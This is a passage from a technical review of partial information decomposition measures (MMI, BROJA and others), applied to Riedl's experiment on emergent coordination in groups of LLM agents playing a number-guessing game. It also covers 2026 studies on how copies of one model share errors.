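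The review also proves a theorem that helps to explain the disagreement. No function that meets the three original requirements can obey a chain rule, which would let an analyst add up the redundancy about a joint target one component at a time. The proof uses two independent fair bits, like the agents' digits. Suppose we start with whether the digits match. Neither digit reveals this alone, so the redundancy is zero. Once we know whether they match, each digit determines the other, which brings the total to 1 bit. If we start instead with the first agent's digit, the redundancy is zero because the second agent's digit gives no information about it. Once we know the first digit, it gives no further information about the second, so the total remains zero. MMI gives 1 bit, as in the first order, and BROJA gives zero, as in the second.

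Allowing renaming can also hide an exchange between agents. Suppose the two agents copy each other's digits instead of repeating their own. The next state is then the same list in reverse order. All 19 functions allow renaming, so they all give the same decomposition as for agents that ignore each other, and none can detect the exchange from the joint next state. To detect it, the analyst has to check which agent's past predicts which agent's future.

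### The case for MMI

For pairs of agents, BROJA may look like the obvious replacement. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* suggests that analysts studying a system's joint future may reasonably expect independent sources to provide only unique information. BROJA meets that expectation and satisfies more of the proposed properties than any other function in the review.

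But it makes synergy depend awkwardly on how detailed the target is. If the target for the uncoupled agents is instead whether their next digits match, this is the exclusive-or case again, and any function with nonnegative parts gives 1 bit of synergy. BROJA thus gives 1 bit of synergy about whether the digits match but none about the joint future, which includes that fact. Rauh and colleagues showed that the identity axiom forces this result. Redundancy can behave in the same way. Under BROJA, the two reviewers have 0.311 bits of redundancy about the contract's outcome but none about the list of verdicts that determines it.

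BROJA conflicts with the theory of emergence in *Reconciling emergences*, in which emergence capacity is never smaller than the practical criterion. When the macro signal is whether the uncoupled agents' digits match, the practical criterion is +1, but their emergence capacity under BROJA is zero. Using MMI avoids this contradiction.

On that theory, the bit of synergy from MMI correctly indicates that the pair has a collective feature, whether the digits match, that predicts its own future better than the agents' separate states do. Rosas and colleagues similarly interpret the bit from synergistic disclosure as the most synergy the two sources could have about any target. Neither figure is evidence that the agents interact.

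### How often the functions agree

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the desired properties are incompatible. They argue that many of the functions agree in practice, and that analysts should choose among them according to the data and the problem. They also concede that MMI may not be an appropriate exact measure for non-Gaussian data.

There is good evidence that the definitions agree on typical distributions. Rosas and colleagues drew distributions at random and compared the synergy under six definitions. Four of them (BROJA, the Williams-Beer function, the definition of James and colleagues, and one other) correlated with one another above 0.94. Synergistic disclosure correlated with the others at around 0.70, and the remaining measure at around 0.50.

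A high correlation across random distributions is only weak evidence that two measures will agree about agents with persistent behaviour. Random draws will rarely resemble independent agents that remember their own states, and two measures can rank systems almost identically but differ on which ones have no synergy. In the random distributions that Harder and colleagues examined, the Williams-Beer function exceeded their own redundancy function by more as the number of possible target values grew. A joint next state has more possible values than either agent's next state. The agreement that Barrett proved for Gaussian data does not cover joint next states either, because it requires the target to be a single number.

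An analyst can still draw some conclusions without settling on a function. The following hold for every decomposition that satisfies the standard two-source equations and has no negative parts:

- If one agent's state adds nothing about the target once the other's is known, the synergy is zero. Bertschinger and colleagues derive this directly from the equations.
- If two agents together supply more information than the sum of what each supplies alone, the synergy is at least as large as the excess.
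- Since no such function gives more synergy than MMI, a true MMI synergy of zero means that none of them would find any.

Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that BROJA gives the least synergy among continuous functions whose unique information depends only on each source's own relation to the target. Reporting BROJA and MMI together therefore gives the full range of synergy for that class. The range is 0 to 1 for the uncoupled agents and the single value 0.5 for the contract. The definition of James and colleagues can give the contract only 0.270 bits because it falls outside the class.

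Synergy minus redundancy is the same whichever redundancy function is used. It is zero for two agents with no coupling and no shared input, because their separate contributions add up to the whole. Sampling error aside, a positive difference shows that the agents either influence each other or share an input, such as the random instruction to keep or flip that both agents received in an earlier example. A difference of zero does not show that the agents are independent, because two agents that copy each other's digits also score zero.

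## A controlled experiment with groups of identical agents

Riedl released his experiment in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each group in the main experiment has ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1. The feedback on the group's total is the only thing that changes from round to round and reaches every agent, so agents can influence one another only through that feedback.

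### The guessing game

Robert Goldstone and colleagues devised the number-guessing game for groups of people. Each guess is a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds once the guesses add up to the hidden target. The agents do not know the size of their group. Each agent's prompt lists its own earlier guesses and whether the group's total was too high or too low each time. It also recommends binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback leaves open.

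Binary search works for one player but usually fails for ten who apply it identically. Suppose the target is 55. All ten agents guess 25, and the total of 250 is too high. They guess 12 and then 6, and the totals of 120 and 60 are still too high. At 3 the total drops to 30, which is too low, so they try 4 and then 5, for totals of 40 and 50. Each agent now has evidence that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, with no whole number in between. If the agents keep moving together, the total alternates between 50 and 60. Riedl uses the same target to explain why the group needs complementary strategies. Ten identical guesses always sum to a multiple of ten, so the agents can reach 55 only by guessing different numbers, for example with five of them on 5 and five on 6.

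Random sampling can make the copies diverge, because once two agents make different first guesses, their prompts contain different histories. In a preliminary experiment, Riedl ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents at temperatures from 0 to 1. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. One would expect this temperature effect if chance differences help identical agents diverge. Riedl chose groups of ten for the main experiment because that size seemed the most difficult.

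### Three prompts

The main experiment has 600 groups at temperature 1, with 200 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents receive only the game instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also receives a short biography, for example one about a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. GPT-4.1 wrote a single set of 20 biographies, and each group uses ten of them.

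The third condition keeps the personas and adds an instruction to think about the other agents. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about what others think. Binary search is still the first approach in the prompt, and the secondary approach is for the agent to think about what others might guess, consider whether they are guessing higher or lower, and adapt its own adjustment "to complement the group".

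The agents' written reasoning shows that some of them tried to do this. In the third round of one game, two agents in the same group received identical feedback. One chose 6 because it thought others might choose 4 or 5, or else 7 or 8. The other expected others to round up, so it rounded down to 8.

Apart from chance and the random targets, the groups differ only in their prompts, so any systematic difference between conditions is an effect of the prompts. But the instruction in the third condition describes the division of labour that solves the game, so roles that appear there are not entirely spontaneous. The experiment also never tests the instruction without personas, so it cannot show what the instruction would do by itself.

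### From guesses to scores

Riedl's macro signal is the group's total error, which is the sum of the agents' deviations from an equal share of the target. He divides the error into two bins, like the deviations, and sets the boundary by quantile so that each bin holds about half of the values.

Riedl uses only two bins because the logs are short, although this loses a great deal of detail. The pair test needs the joint frequencies of two agents' present bins and their joint next state, which gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. Three bins would give 81. A game of 15 rounds has only 14 steps from one round to the next, so many combinations will never occur even with two bins. To limit the resulting errors, Riedl also uses estimates that add half a count to every combination.

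The pair score is the median emergence capacity of the 45 pairs. The main analysis uses the Williams-Beer redundancy function, with MMI as a robustness check, although Riedl and Rosas name MMI when they later describe the experiment. Riedl calls MMI the conservative choice because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but for two sources, higher redundancy also means higher synergy.

Riedl checks the practical criterion by replacing the group error with the first principal component, the weighted combination of guesses that varies most.

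A third test concerns groups of three agents. It uses the information that three agents' present bins carry about the next group error V,

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

and the gain over the best pair among them,

G₃ = I₃ − max(I₂),

where I₂ is the information that a pair carries about the same error. Riedl takes the median over all 120 triplets. He interprets a high I₃ as a sign that the agents' behaviour is organized around the common goal, and a positive G₃ as structure that no pair captures.

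However, G₃ can be positive even when the agents don't affect one another. Suppose three isolated agents each keep repeating their own random bin, and the next error is high whenever at least two of those bins are high. The three bins together determine the error's bin, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. Any two determine it only when they agree, which is half the time, so a pair carries 0.5 bits and G₃ is 0.5.

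A test for stable roles avoids bins and information theory altogether. It fits each agent's deviation d in round t with a statistical model of the form

dᵢₜ = β + uₜ + aᵢ + bᵢt + εᵢₜ.

Here β is an overall average, uₜ is a shift common to all agents in that round, and ε is noise. The term aᵢ is a constant difference between agent i and the others, as when one agent regularly guesses low. The term bᵢ lets the agent's contribution change at its own rate. Riedl fits the model without aᵢ and bᵢ, then with aᵢ, then with both, and tests whether each addition improves the fit. He counts a group as differentiated if either addition gives a p-value below 0.05. Because there are two tests, somewhat more than 5% of groups without roles could pass by chance.

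### Shuffled and simulated groups

Short logs can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compares each group's log with shuffled versions of itself, 200 of them in most analyses. A group's p-value reflects how often the shuffled versions score at least as high as the real log. One kind of shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps each round's total the same but removes stable roles, because each column of the table no longer follows a single agent.

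The other shuffle changes the order of events, and the paper describes it in two different ways. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents, which would mean shifting each agent's series separately. According to the appendix, it cuts the log into short blocks of rounds and rearranges the blocks for all agents together. This keeps the agents aligned within each round but breaks up each agent's own sequence.

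The choice matters for uncoupled persistent agents, such as the earlier pair, in which each agent repeats its last digit 90% of the time. In a long log, the Williams-Beer function and MMI both give this pair 0.531 bits of synergy. Shifting the two series separately leaves each agent as persistent as before, so the shifted data also give 0.531 bits and the pair correctly fails the test.

Now suppose the analyst shuffles blocks of two rounds, moving both agents' entries together. Half of the steps from one round to the next fall inside a block and are preserved, while the other half connect unrelated rounds. Direct calculation gives a shuffled synergy of only 0.144 bits. The real log's synergy is much higher, so the pair passes the test even though neither agent affects the other.

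The appendix's account fits the main text's reference to a block-shuffled null model with blocks of two rounds, and Riedl and Rosas's recommendation of block-shuffled data for time series. If the code follows the appendix, a significant pair score does not rule out uncoupled persistent agents. Swapping guesses between agents within each round does not rule them out either, because it also destroys each agent's continuity.

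Riedl also deals with persistence by subtracting each agent's linear trend over the rounds, and his strictest results combine this with the block shuffle. As another control, he simulates groups of naive agents that follow binary search without any randomness, and removes the behaviour these simulations predict. The simulated groups generally swing between too high and too low and succeed only when the target is divisible by the group size. Riedl and Rosas cite this baseline as a control for autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its own recent past.

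Both corrections remove some kinds of persistence, namely steady drift and the regularities of binary search. But an agent may also tend to guess high for several rounds and then low for several more. Neither correction removes that tendency, and two independent agents with it would still show pair synergy.

To draw conclusions about many groups, Riedl combines their p-values using Fisher's method, described below. He also subtracts the median of each group's shuffled scores from its real score to get a corrected score, then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the corrected scores tend to be above zero.

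### Synergy between pairs

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but pair synergy varied. It was significant in about 32% of all groups, far more than the 5% expected by chance.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy, main analysis | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same with MMI and a different bias correction | 22% | 26% | 12.4% |
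| Corrected pair synergy above zero, three bins (p) | 0.0004 | 0.0000032 | 0.991 |
| Corrected practical criterion above zero, two bins (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Corrected practical criterion above zero, three bins (p) | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

(For the plain groups under MMI, the appendix prints 0.22%, but only 22% is consistent with the overall figure of 20%.)

The instruction to think about others reduced pair synergy. With two bins, the corrected scores in that condition were only marginally above zero (p = 0.099). With three bins and the linear trends removed, the plain and persona groups still passed the test for scores above zero, but the groups told to think about others did not (p = 0.991). A p-value that high means their scores tended to be below those of the shuffled logs. This failure is important because Riedl added the three-bin analysis to address the concern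 that two bins can blur roles and inflate synergy.

Riedl writes in a plain-language summary of the work that the instruction produces "strong, sustained emergence capacity", but his figures for the pair measure show the opposite.

Within the limits of the null model, the result for the other two conditions is solid. It holds with a different redundancy function, a different bias correction and a third bin. But if the shuffle is the one in the appendix, persistent agents without any coupling could pass all of these checks. Comparing conditions does not remove this problem, because a prompt that asks agents to adapt to others may make them less persistent.

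### The practical criterion

The evidence from the practical criterion is less clear. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed it individually at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and within each condition.

Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over all groups, so many moderately low p-values can produce an extreme total even if few of them are below 0.05. For 200 groups to reach a combined p-value of 10⁻¹⁶, the geometric mean of their p-values has to be about 0.18, compared with about 0.37 by chance. Most groups would therefore have to score a little above their shuffled versions. The extreme total could also be an artifact, because a group that beats all 200 of its shuffled versions can receive a p-value of exactly zero, depending on how the program counts, and a single zero makes the total infinite.

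The combined p-value depends heavily on the p-values that are not individually significant. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, 3.3% of groups passed, almost the same share as with GPT-4.1, but the combined p-value was 1.

Even a valid combined result would show only that the null model fails to fit at least one group. It would not show that most groups have the property, or which groups do.

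The corrected scores do not depend on Fisher's method, and in all three conditions they tended to be above zero. Their median was 0.187 for the raw data, 0.073 after Riedl removed linear trends, and 0.110 after he removed the behaviour of the simulated binary searchers. With linear trends removed, more than a quarter of the groups scored below zero.

A signal with two values can carry at most 1 bit about its own future, so the practical criterion can never exceed 1 bit, yet the highest corrected score is 4.88. The shuffled versions of that group must have scored several bits below zero, which happens when the calculation subtracts information that many agents share. A corrected score can therefore be positive when the criterion is negative, but the theorem that connects the criterion to synergy applies only when the criterion is positive.

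Riedl and Rosas also warn that if the individual agents carry almost no information about the next group error, a positive score shows only that the current group error predicts the next one.

Game length could also distort the results, since a group stops playing when it succeeds. Riedl therefore repeated the calculation using only the first 15 rounds. About 5% of groups then passed individually. The combined test was significant for the plain groups and the groups told to think about others, and marginal for the persona groups (p = 0.059). With only ten rounds, it remained significant only for the groups told to think about others (p = 0.028). Ten rounds provide very little data, which alone may explain why the other two conditions were not significant.

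### Triplets, roles and the meaning of coordination

The instruction to think about others had its clearest effect on I₃, the information that three agents carry about the next group error. I₃ was higher with this instruction than in either of the other two conditions (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Riedl and Rosas divide I₃ by the entropy of the group error and call the result total stability. Total stability was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona groups, and clearly elevated in the groups told to think about others (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). They compare the instruction to a control that moves the group from chaotic behaviour into a stable state.

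Agents in the groups that thought about others carried more information about what the group would do next, but a third agent added no more to the best pair than in the other conditions. This gain over the best pair, G₃, was smaller than in the plain groups (p = 0.036) and did not differ significantly from the gain in the persona groups (p = 0.842). About 20% of groups had a significant gain, and the combined test was significant in every condition.

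These figures fit overlapping information better than complementary information. In the discussion, Riedl partly agrees, describing the agents in this condition as more integrated along "highly overlapping task-relevant information", which they can then use synergistically. But the 2026 position paper by Riedl and Rosas says that the same instruction "shifts coordination toward synergy dominance". The lower pair synergy and the lack of improvement in triplet gain are both evidence against this later description. The position paper also says the experiment found synergy in pairs of agents rather than triplets, although the original paper reports a significant triplet gain in every condition.

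A high I₃ also may not indicate alignment on a goal. Only 2% of the GPT-4.1 groups had an individually significant I₃, compared with 15.8% of the Llama 3.1 8B groups, which nearly always failed. The Llama groups were stuck in the oscillation described above, which makes the next error easy to predict from almost any agent's last guess. Riedl recognizes this pattern and calls the Llama groups' emergence mostly spurious. But I₃ alone does not distinguish a group whose agents have settled into useful roles from one whose agents' guesses oscillate together.

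The statistical model of the agents' deviations provides better evidence of roles. Agents were differentiated in many of the plain groups, in more of the persona groups, and most often in the groups that thought about others. Agents changed at significantly different rates in 32% of groups, so the synergy might have come only from agents adjusting at different speeds. Riedl's main reply is that the model also shows constant differences between agents, and that synergy remains after he removes the trends.

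He adds that more groups had a significant triplet gain when tested against shuffling time than against swapping agents within rounds, and he takes this as a sign of persistent identities. The comparison seems to support a weaker conclusion. If shuffling time lowers the score more than swapping agents does, the order of events matters more than which agent made which guess.

Riedl found no detectable effect from the content of the personas. The presence of particular personas did not predict success, the number of rounds, synergy or redundancy. The diversity of a group's ten personas, based on another language model's similarity ratings, also made no detectable difference. Any biography seems to give an agent something to base its behaviour on.

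### Whether synergy helped

Groups that fail play longer, which gives them more time to develop complicated patterns, so simply comparing them with successful groups could make synergy look harmful. To avoid this, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups had finished before then and had no score, so he weighted the remaining groups based on how likely a group with the same target was to last ten rounds. A target's difficulty depends partly on its remainder after division by ten, because a small remainder is easier to hit by luck.

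The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did alone. In a regression on log odds, this coefficient means that a one-unit increase in redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by about 1.27, and vice versa. Riedl concludes that a group needs both redundancy, which keeps the agents aligned on the target, and synergy, which lets them contribute different things.

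This account of the game is plausible, since agents that ignore the feedback and agents that respond to it identically will both usually fail. But the measures also allow another explanation. The regression uses MMI, which gives two independent agents equal amounts of synergy and redundancy. Both amounts grow as the agents' behavior becomes steadier, so high values of both may partly reflect steadiness. Steadiness could help by itself in this game, because an agent that behaves steadily makes the feedback easier for others to use.

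Riedl also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved performance by raising synergy. The estimated indirect effect was 0.034, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.07 (p = 0.053). Although this estimate concerns the early rounds, it is hard to reconcile with the lower pair synergy over full games. The instruction's total effect was too small to produce a significant difference in success.

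### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Where the table gives three values, they are for the plain, persona and think-about-others conditions.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 11 / 14 / 5.5 | 53 / 59 / 61 | 60 / 75 / 71 | 51 / 71 / 58 |
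| Differentiated groups (%) | 86 / 92 / 80 | 68 / 77 / 86 | 64 / 77 / 86 | 89 / 94 / 97 |
| Corrected pair synergy above zero (p) | 0.252 / 0.020 / 0.061 | 0.110 / 0.012 / 0.200 | 0.006 / 0.193 / 0.003 | all below 10⁻⁹ |
| Practical criterion, combined p | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.662 | 0.00024 |
| I₃, combined p | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| G₃, combined p | 1.000 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

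The finding about roles carries over best across models. In the three more capable models, the share of differentiated groups rose when agents were given personas, and rose again when they were also told to think about others. Most of the Llama 8B groups were differentiated too, but nearly all of them failed, so differentiation is not enough for success.

The conditions that produced significant pair synergy differed between models. Both Llama models showed it only in the persona condition, Gemini in the other two conditions, and Qwen3 in all three. The effect of prompts on synergy in GPT-4.1 may therefore be specific to that model.

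Riedl reports that groups of Llama 8B agents instructed to think about others did significantly worse than plain groups (p = 0.007), and he suggests that the model is too weak to carry out the instruction. With 200 groups per condition, however, that p-value matches the comparison with the persona groups, and the comparison with the plain groups gives a p-value of about 0.10.

Qwen3 had a different problem. It reasons at length before answering, and its reasoning often looped once the feedback conflicted with binary search. An agent that had heard 8 was too low and 9 was too high would keep rereading the instructions for a whole number in between. Others alternated between searching for the midpoint and adjusting to the group. Some tried to work out what the rest were guessing, and in one set of traces the agents assumed that everyone else was keeping the same guess because otherwise the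 problem had no end. The agents often noticed the oscillation but still could not decide on a guess, which Riedl calls "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

The prompt for the Qwen3 agents included an extra line to get them to finish, which told them to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering it more than once. This directly instructs them to be persistent. The Qwen3 groups had by far the strongest evidence of pair synergy of the four models, but their I₃ was not significant. This is what one would expect if agents carried their own states forward without organizing them around the group's error. It does not prove that persistence explains the synergy score, but it makes the Qwen3 result weak evidence that coordination produces synergy.

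### What the design cannot show

All the agents in a group run on the same model, so the experiment can show that agents with identical weights develop different roles. This is enough to refute the idea that shared weights force agents to act alike. However, the experiment cannot show whether shared weights make a group more redundant, because it has no mixed-model groups. Comparing GPT-4.1 groups with Llama groups doesn't answer that question, because it changes the model of all ten agents at once, along with their ability to play the game.

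The coupling is also unusually narrow. An agent influences the others only when its guess changes whether the total is too high or too low, or completes the target. All the groups have this coupling, and no condition replaces the real feedback with feedback from another game. Such a control would measure how much synergy the coupling adds, because the agents would be equally persistent but unable to influence one another. The results do not extend directly to agents that exchange messages, which can pass on far more than 1 bit per round.

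Riedl acknowledges several limits. He studied a single task, chosen because it directly rewards complementary behaviour. His pair measure misses synergy that exists only among three or more agents, and entropy is hard to estimate from so little data. Synergy, redundancy and performance also develop together, so it is hard to tell which causes the others.

He also warns against taking synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness. In his framework it is "a structural property of part-whole relationships", and he points out that it also arises among simple reinforcement learners and in models of contagion.

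## What is observed in agents that run on the same model

Riedl's experiment had no mixed-model groups, but several studies from 2026 compare copies of one model with mixtures of models. Most of them look at errors and how often copies get the same questions wrong.

### The effective number of agents

Suppose k agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance v, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of

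v (1 + (k − 1) r) / k.

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) r).

If the errors are uncorrelated, all k agents count, and if they are identical, only one does. In between, the effective number stays below 1/r, so even a thousand agents whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as fewer than two. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same variance formula for agents that report to a central aggregator, and show that the squared error of the average never falls below rv. (The "synergy" in their title means beating the best single agent on the same budget, which has nothing to do with the informational kind.)

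### Thirty guesses at one number

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, often by multiplying several rough guesses. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 529 such questions to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Copies of each model worked in teams of 2 to 30 and produced about 2.5 million answers before communicating. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of +1.

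Each answer's error has three parts: the model's overall bias, a further error shared by all the model's answers to the same question, and a remainder specific to that answer. The correlation between two answers from the same model, taken over all the questions, is the second part's share of the variance, and it was typically 0.906. Thirty copies therefore count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 agents. In practice, the typical error of a team of thirty was only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's. If the copies had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have removed 74% to 79% of the error.

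On any fixed question, however, the copies behaved independently. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for the question and the run, the remaining errors of two teammates correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032, as would be expected if constant weights carry no information within a log. The correlation of 0.906 arises because the questions vary and all the copies respond to each one in the same way, which makes the question a common cause.

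Answers from different models correlated at 0.591. By the same formula, thirty agents with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.65 independent agents. Sharing weights clearly matters, but using different models raises the effective number by only about half an agent out of a possible thirty. Much of the redundancy must therefore come from the questions and from knowledge the models share.

Other comparisons in the study support this. Two models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.833 when the models came from the same family and 0.825 when they came from different families. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, although this tendency explained only about 17% of the variance that copies of a model share. Fortuna and Bertalanič don't determine what causes the rest. Similar training text, features of the questions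 or mistakes in the answer key could each produce it. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed little.

Communication made the copies' answers more alike without making them much more accurate. After two rounds in which agents saw their teammates' answers and revised their own, the spread within teams of five had fallen by 93%, while the error common to all copies had hardly changed. Agents that revised alone gained at least as much accuracy, and their answers spread further apart. A software fault garbled the teammates' numbers shown to some agents, but excluding those teams did not change the result for identical copies.

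Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1 more than quadrupled the spread but changed the team's error by only about 1%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy worked better, with an error 6.6% below that of the same models' single-model teams. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team running only the most accurate model.

The correlation of 0.906 depends on the questions as well as the models. It fell to 0.733 on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, although so few questions give only a rough estimate. The models were small by current standards, and Fortuna and Bertalanič disabled the models' extended reasoning, so the numbers may not hold for frontier models.

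### Copies that misread the same player

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) included stronger models and used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from the others. Each of the four players secretly followed one of two conventions. Under convention A, a hint about colour meant "play the newest card" and a hint about number meant "keep these cards". Convention B reversed these meanings. Five language models read transcripts of the first two rounds of 250 games and inferred every player's convention, with four separate samples from each model for each game.

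Each player has three teammates who need to read that player correctly. In a clone team, the three readings are separate samples from one model. Beaumaster and Schrater count how often all three are wrong and convert this into a different effective number:

Effective observers = ln P(all three wrong) / ln P(one wrong).

This is the number of independent observers, each as accurate as the model, that would all fail together just as rarely. It cannot be compared with the figures from the Fermi study, which concern the variance of an average. The table includes only players who had received a hint, because the hints and the responses to them were the evidence about a player's convention.

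| Observers | One wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini copies | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 copies | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 copies | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 copies | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.11 |
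| Mixture of the four Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The more accurate a model was, the less its copies could correct one another's errors. When one sample from GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, the other three samples misread the same player 41% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the figure was 78%. As models improve, they seem to lose their occasional errors before their systematic ones, which all copies share.

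Some players are hard for any language model to read. To separate this from the effect of running on one model, Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model in which only a player's difficulty and a language model's accuracy affect the chance of an error. Over all players, the statistical model predicted that three copies would fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent observers. The observed range was 3.5 to 18.6 times. Difficulty accounted for all the joint failures of GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, but Opus 5.5 copies failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted. For the Claude mixture, this ratio was 1.02, which is almost no excess.

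The excess is good evidence that running on one model makes agents fail together more often than hard questions alone would. Difficulty is still the larger factor, even for Opus 5.5, and people show the same pattern without sharing any weights. Three people who labelled the same photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as independent labellers of the same accuracy would be. The ratio was 2.7 for judgements of emotion in video clips and for forecasts of world events.

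Joint failure also hurt performance in the game. With two or more lives, teams of Claude copies did worse than teams with the same accuracy and independent errors in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in six. The paper describes this as a loss of redundancy in the engineering sense of having a backup, but the same copies are more redundant in the informational sense.

More reasoning did not help. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate about players who had received a hint, and it had 1.10 effective observers. Beaumaster and Schrater tested only one family of prompts. The observers never discussed their readings, so the study does not show whether discussion would expose a blind spot that all the copies have.

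### Effective channels

An analyst who does not know the right answers cannot compute errors. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, therefore estimate the number of "effective channels" from the agents' texts:

1. An embedding model converts each agent's full output into a vector of length one, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions.
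2. The cosine similarities between all pairs of vectors form a matrix. Dividing it by the number of agents gives it eigenvalues λⱼ that add up to 1.
3. The number of effective channels is K* = 2^(−Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ).

K* is 1 if all the outputs point in the same direction and equals the number of agents if they are all at right angles to each other. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so K* is 1.22.

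The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, with 2 to 16 agents that either voted or debated. Teams whose agents differed in both model and persona did best. Two such agents reached 67.7% accuracy by voting, compared with 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. This comparison somewhat favours mixtures because the figure for identical agents is the average over the three models, not the best one's result. In the Fermi study, mixtures also beat the average of the teams that used only one of their models, but not the best model.

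On ARC, a set of school science questions, voting teams had the following results:

| Agents | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1.201 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.349 | 81.5% |
| Different models, one prompt | 1.245 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.521 | 87.5% |

Giving agents on a single model different personas made their texts more varied than changing the model did, which is further evidence that agents with identical weights can produce different outputs. But the extra variety hardly improved accuracy, and in debates accuracy fell slightly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures diversity of meaning rather than information about the task. K* also depends on the embedding model, and it predicts accuracy better on reasoning problems than on knowledge questions.

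### What errors leave out

A high error correlation limits what another agent can add. In the following calculation, two agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, as in the first section, but their errors now have the correlations found in the Fermi study. (Those were errors in numerical estimates, so the figures are only an illustration.)

| Error correlation | Effective number | Both agents about the answer (bits) | Added by the second agent (bits) |
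|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.742 | 0.211 |
| 0.591 | 1.26 | 0.594 | 0.063 |
| 0.906 | 1.05 | 0.544 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |

The last column is the second agent's unique information plus the synergy. If neither quantity is negative, copies whose errors correlate at 0.906 can have at most 0.013 bits of synergy about this answer. Synergy minus redundancy falls from −0.320 bits in the first row to −0.531 in the last, so redundancy exceeds synergy by more when the agents' errors are more correlated.

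The effective number of agents does not measure redundant information. When the Hanabi transcripts contained no hint to a player, most samples answered "A", the convention that the prompt listed first. Two copies that always answer "A" make the same errors, so they count as one agent, but their answers carry no information about the player.

Low correlation between errors can also occur with or without synergy. In an earlier example, two copies each hold one random binary digit, and the question is whether the digits differ. If we treat each copy's digit as its answer, with 1 for yes, each copy is wrong half the time, the errors are independent, and the effective number is 2. Two agents that answer by flipping coins have the same pattern of errors. But the copies' digits together determine the answer, with 1 bit of synergy, while the coin flips carry no information about it.

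The joint distribution of errors is identical in the two cases, so no statistic based on errors alone can distinguish them, including the correlation and the rate at which all the agents fail together. To detect the synergy, an analyst has to keep the agents' answers and measure how well they predict the target together. Voting also discards the synergy, since a vote between the two digits does no better than chance.

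K* has the same limitation. "My digit is 0" and "My digit is 1" are almost the same sentence, so K* would probably be close to 1 for a pair that is purely synergistic. The theory behind K* includes a measure of joint information, but its bound for agents that work in parallel assumes that their outputs are independent once the question and the right answer are known. That assumption rules out net synergy because it caps the joint information at the sum of what the agents supply separately, which is zero for the two digits.

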